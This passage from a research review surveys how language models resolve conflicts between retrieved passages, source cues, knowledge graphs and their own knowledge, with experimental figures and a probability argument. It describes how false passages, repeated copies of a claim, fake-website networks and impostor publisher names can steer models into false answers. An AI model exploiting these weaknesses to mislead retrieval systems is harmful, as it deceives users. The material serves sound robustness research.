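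The baseline prompt allowed a model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and instructed it to give the answer it believed when the two conflicted. A second prompt instructed the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and then either answer from the passage or decline to answer. Developers might well add such a check as a safeguard.

| Events | Model | False answer from false passage, baseline | Same, with check | Right answer from true passage, baseline | Same, with check |
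|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training ended | GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| Before training ended | o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| After training ended | GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| After training ended | o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |

On the older events, the check made both models worse, whether the passages were true or false. For example, one question was which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021. With the check, o4-mini answered with the invented "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage gave that name, and declined to answer when the passage gave the correct name, the America First Caucus.

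Lai and Huang trace the harm to a second instruction in the prompt. Besides asking for a check, the prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, and a fluent false passage passes a consistency check. On 902 of the newest questions, they tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. All five models tested then gave the false answer about 97% of the time, more often than under the baseline. Adding the check lowered the rate, though only to 95.6% for o4-mini.

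A different prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and put the model's own knowledge first, worked better. On the older events, it recovered 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers lost because of the check, and accuracy on true passages changed by less than a point. On the newest events, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time because it had almost no knowledge of its own to weigh against the passage. Gemini wrote the passages and graded the answers. No person reviewed the grades, but GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample.

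### Relevance counts for more than signs of credibility

Documents often disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these contests it wins, with each pair shown in both orders.

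They then had a model edit the paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. Adding scientific references or information, or making the tone more objective, had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Placing the line "The following text is about the question" and the question at the top raised it substantially. In all the models except GPT-4, paragraphs that resembled the question more closely also won more often.

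Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and left out the pages' web addresses and dates, which people use to judge a page. Their examples also show that some conflicts are not real. One page places coral snakes in Africa and another places them in the southern United States. Both are right because there are two groups of coral snakes, so it would be a mistake to choose one page over the other.

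### Publisher, date and repetition

When a document does name its source, the source affects which document models favour. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, so that the models had no knowledge of their own to draw on. Each table was attributed to an invented source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

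This is roughly the order that many people would choose, but it is easily disrupted. The researchers presented one government table with two copies of a conflicting table from social media, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed compared with presenting one copy of each.

- Two different accounts, one copy of the table each: 33.9 points towards social media on average
- The same account, with its table printed twice: 30.0 points
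- Two accounts named above a single table: 6.2 points

So the models hardly reacted to a second source, but they did react to seeing the same text again, which adds no evidence when it comes from the same account. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original order of preference.

Networks of fake websites exploit the same weakness on a larger scale. Auditors such as NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, have asked chatbots about invented claims published across these networks and found that chatbots repeated some of them. Schuster and colleagues connect their repetition result to a 2024 audit of this kind. A chatbot that searches the web is most vulnerable when a claim is so new or obscure that nobody has refuted it yet, because the search may find only copies of the claim.

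Real publisher names also affect which sources models prefer. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different publishers to pieces with the same content and asked 12 mostly small models to pick the better one. Some preferences were sensible: the models chose the New England Journal of Medicine for 96% of health papers but only 19% of computer vision papers. Others were arbitrary. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the name, but in 53% when it saw the organisation's handle on X. Some models favoured outlets with fewer followers. Instructions to disregard the source mostly failed, and an impostor with a similar name could benefit from the original's reputation. The models judged quality rather than truth, so the results show only indirectly what a model would do with two conflicting facts.

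Dates can also mislead models. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put made-up publication dates on passages and had seven older models rank them for relevance. Passages with recent dates rose in the rankings, one by 95 places. When models chose between two equally relevant passages, a date reversed the choice in up to 25% of cases on average. Like the date rule for LLM Wikis, this preference can favour a newer but worse source.

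Preferring new documents also does not make models more likely to update facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, describes tests on facts that change over time or that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted a model's resistance to a document better than the popularity of the fact's subject did. If this holds for current models, they resist documents most on the facts that most need an up-to-date source.

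### Whether reasoning or training helps

Reasoning before answering seems to help less with conflicts than with other tasks, perhaps because a model that starts from a false premise can reason carefully and still reach a false answer. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), turning on a model's reasoning mode raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points when the prompt contained helpful text but by only 2 to 3 when the text was misleading. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that reasons at length. In the baseline condition, they followed a conflicting document 95 to 99% of the time, and none ever gave the right answer.

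*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models could reach correct answers using unreliable evidence but did not lower their confidence to reflect the weak evidence.

Training can make a model rely more on its sources or more on its own knowledge. *ReCon* (2026) summarises one method that rewards a model for preferring an altered document to its own answer, and another, Knowledgeable-R1, that trains it to fall back on its own knowledge when the evidence is misleading. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports from earlier work that training models to follow instructions can, as a side effect, reduce their reliance on documents that conflict with their own knowledge, and that reasoning models sometimes override explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns.

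Schuster and colleagues addressed a narrower fault, that repeating information can change a model's answer. They trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. It also worked on types of source that were not in the training examples. The right behaviour to train towards is clear in this case, unlike when a model must choose between a document and its own knowledge.

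### Graphs that contain wrong triples

A knowledge graph can mislead a model in the same way as a false passage. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a test from Wikidata in which the question stays the same and only the retrieved part of the graph changes. For a question about where Manuel Blum was born, the four versions would be:

- Right: the graph contains (Manuel Blum, born in, Caracas).
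- Missing: someone has removed that triple.
- Wrong: the triple names another city.
- Competing: the graph contains both the right triple and the wrong one.

Pham Van and Tran ran 13 existing methods on two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored them by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, as in AA-Omniscience. With Qwen, methods that rely mainly on the knowledge graph scored between 64 and 72 when the graph was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Two methods that start from the model's own knowledge avoided that loss, but they scored only 40 and 1 when the graph was right.

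The models often answered incorrectly when given a wrong graph, even on questions they had answered correctly without one. With an ordinary prompt that let them use their own knowledge, Qwen gave the right answer for only 8.2% of these wrong graphs and Llama for 12.0%. An outdated triple, such as one that names a former mayor as the current one, would create the same conflict if the model's training data included the new mayor's election.

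Cleaning the graph first would reduce the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, 2025) describes a program that learns a numerical representation of each triple from each of two altered copies of the graph. It gives a triple low confidence if the two representations differ, or if the subject, relation and object fit together badly. A later version also uses the entities' attributes, which helps when neighbouring triples are missing. Zhang tested both versions on graphs with a set share of errors, usually 5%. Such methods look for triples that fit badly with their surroundings, so a wrong but plausible birthplace should be among the hardest errors to find.

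Automatically built graphs can contain many errors even after cleaning. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extracted triples from medical papers on diabetes. On a measure of how many triples were factually correct, a small specialised model scored 69.8% before cleaning and 76.9% after, while a general language model scored 40.2% and 55.6%. If 76.9% of triples are right and the errors are independent, a chain of three triples will be entirely right only 45% of the time (0.769³).

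### Why no fixed rule works

A model that always trusts its sources will repeat a joke as fact even when its own knowledge is correct. In May 2024, Google's AI search results advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread. But models need sources for anything newer than their training data. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly without the article and 97.1% with it.

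The right choice depends on how often each side is right for the kind of question at hand. Suppose a model and the town archive's web page give different opening years for a small museum. The model is right about such museums 30% of the time and the archive's pages 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. We can also assume that two wrong answers never happen to match. Then there are three ways to get a conflict:

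- The page is right and the model wrong: 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665
- The model is right and the page wrong: 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015
- Both are wrong: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

These add up to 0.715, the probability of a conflict. Dividing each by the total gives a 93% chance that the page is right, a 2% chance that the model is right and a 5% chance that neither is. The table repeats the calculation for two other cases.

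| Conflict | Model usually right | Document usually right | Document right this time | Model right this time | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small museum, town archive | 30% | 95% | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| Capital of a country, forum post | 98% | 70% | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| Date of a minor battle, random web page | 60% | 60% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

Always following the document works very well in the first case and very badly in the second, while always following the model does the opposite. In the third case, both rules are wrong more often than right. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the system should decline to answer or report both dates.

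More evidence could settle the third case. Suppose the developer asks the model six times and gets the same date each time, and that the model is this consistent for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Multiplying the three products by these rates raises the probability that the model is right from 37.5% to 71%. This result depends on the two rates being accurate for the question, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

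Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of this. The average score of any fixed rule is

f × (score on right documents) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong documents)

where f is the share of documents that are right. On a chart this is a straight line. The best achievable score is a curve that never drops below any of these lines, and a fixed rule can match it only for some values of f.

The strength of the disagreement does not show which side to believe either. A method called AdaCAD measures how much a document changes the model's word probabilities, and the bigger the change, the harder it pushes the answer towards the document. With Llama on wrong graphs, the push averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. On the questions that Llama knew, AdaCAD answered wrongly for 69.7% of the wrong graphs, against 19.9% for an ordinary prompt. It also had the best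 score of any method on right graphs.

Their own system supplies the two things missing from such rules. The model writes notes on the graph's facts, confirming, contradicting or adding to them, and repeats this several times. A small trained program estimates each note's reliability from signs such as how often it recurs. The user states what share of documents is likely to be right, and the system adjusts its probabilities to match. It declines to answer if no answer's probability exceeds 50%. When one graph in four was right, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, against 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama, against 27.5. When nearly all graphs were right, it did no better than following them.

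The system did less well elsewhere. On *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents were altered, the Llama version scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer scored −9.5. On the unaltered documents, though, that method was 53.9 points behind the Llama version. On questions about housing law, where the model was wrong 60% of the time, the Qwen version scored 2.0, against 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. Its notes were of little use because the model knew so little about the subject.

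The user also has to know what share of the documents are right, which can't be learned from a single question. A developer could estimate it by checking a sample by hand, as Hu and colleagues did with 200 triples from GPTKB. But one figure for a whole collection would treat the town archive and the forum as equally accurate. Google's accuracy scores for individual websites would suit the calculation better, provided they were measured on the kind of fact the user is asking about.
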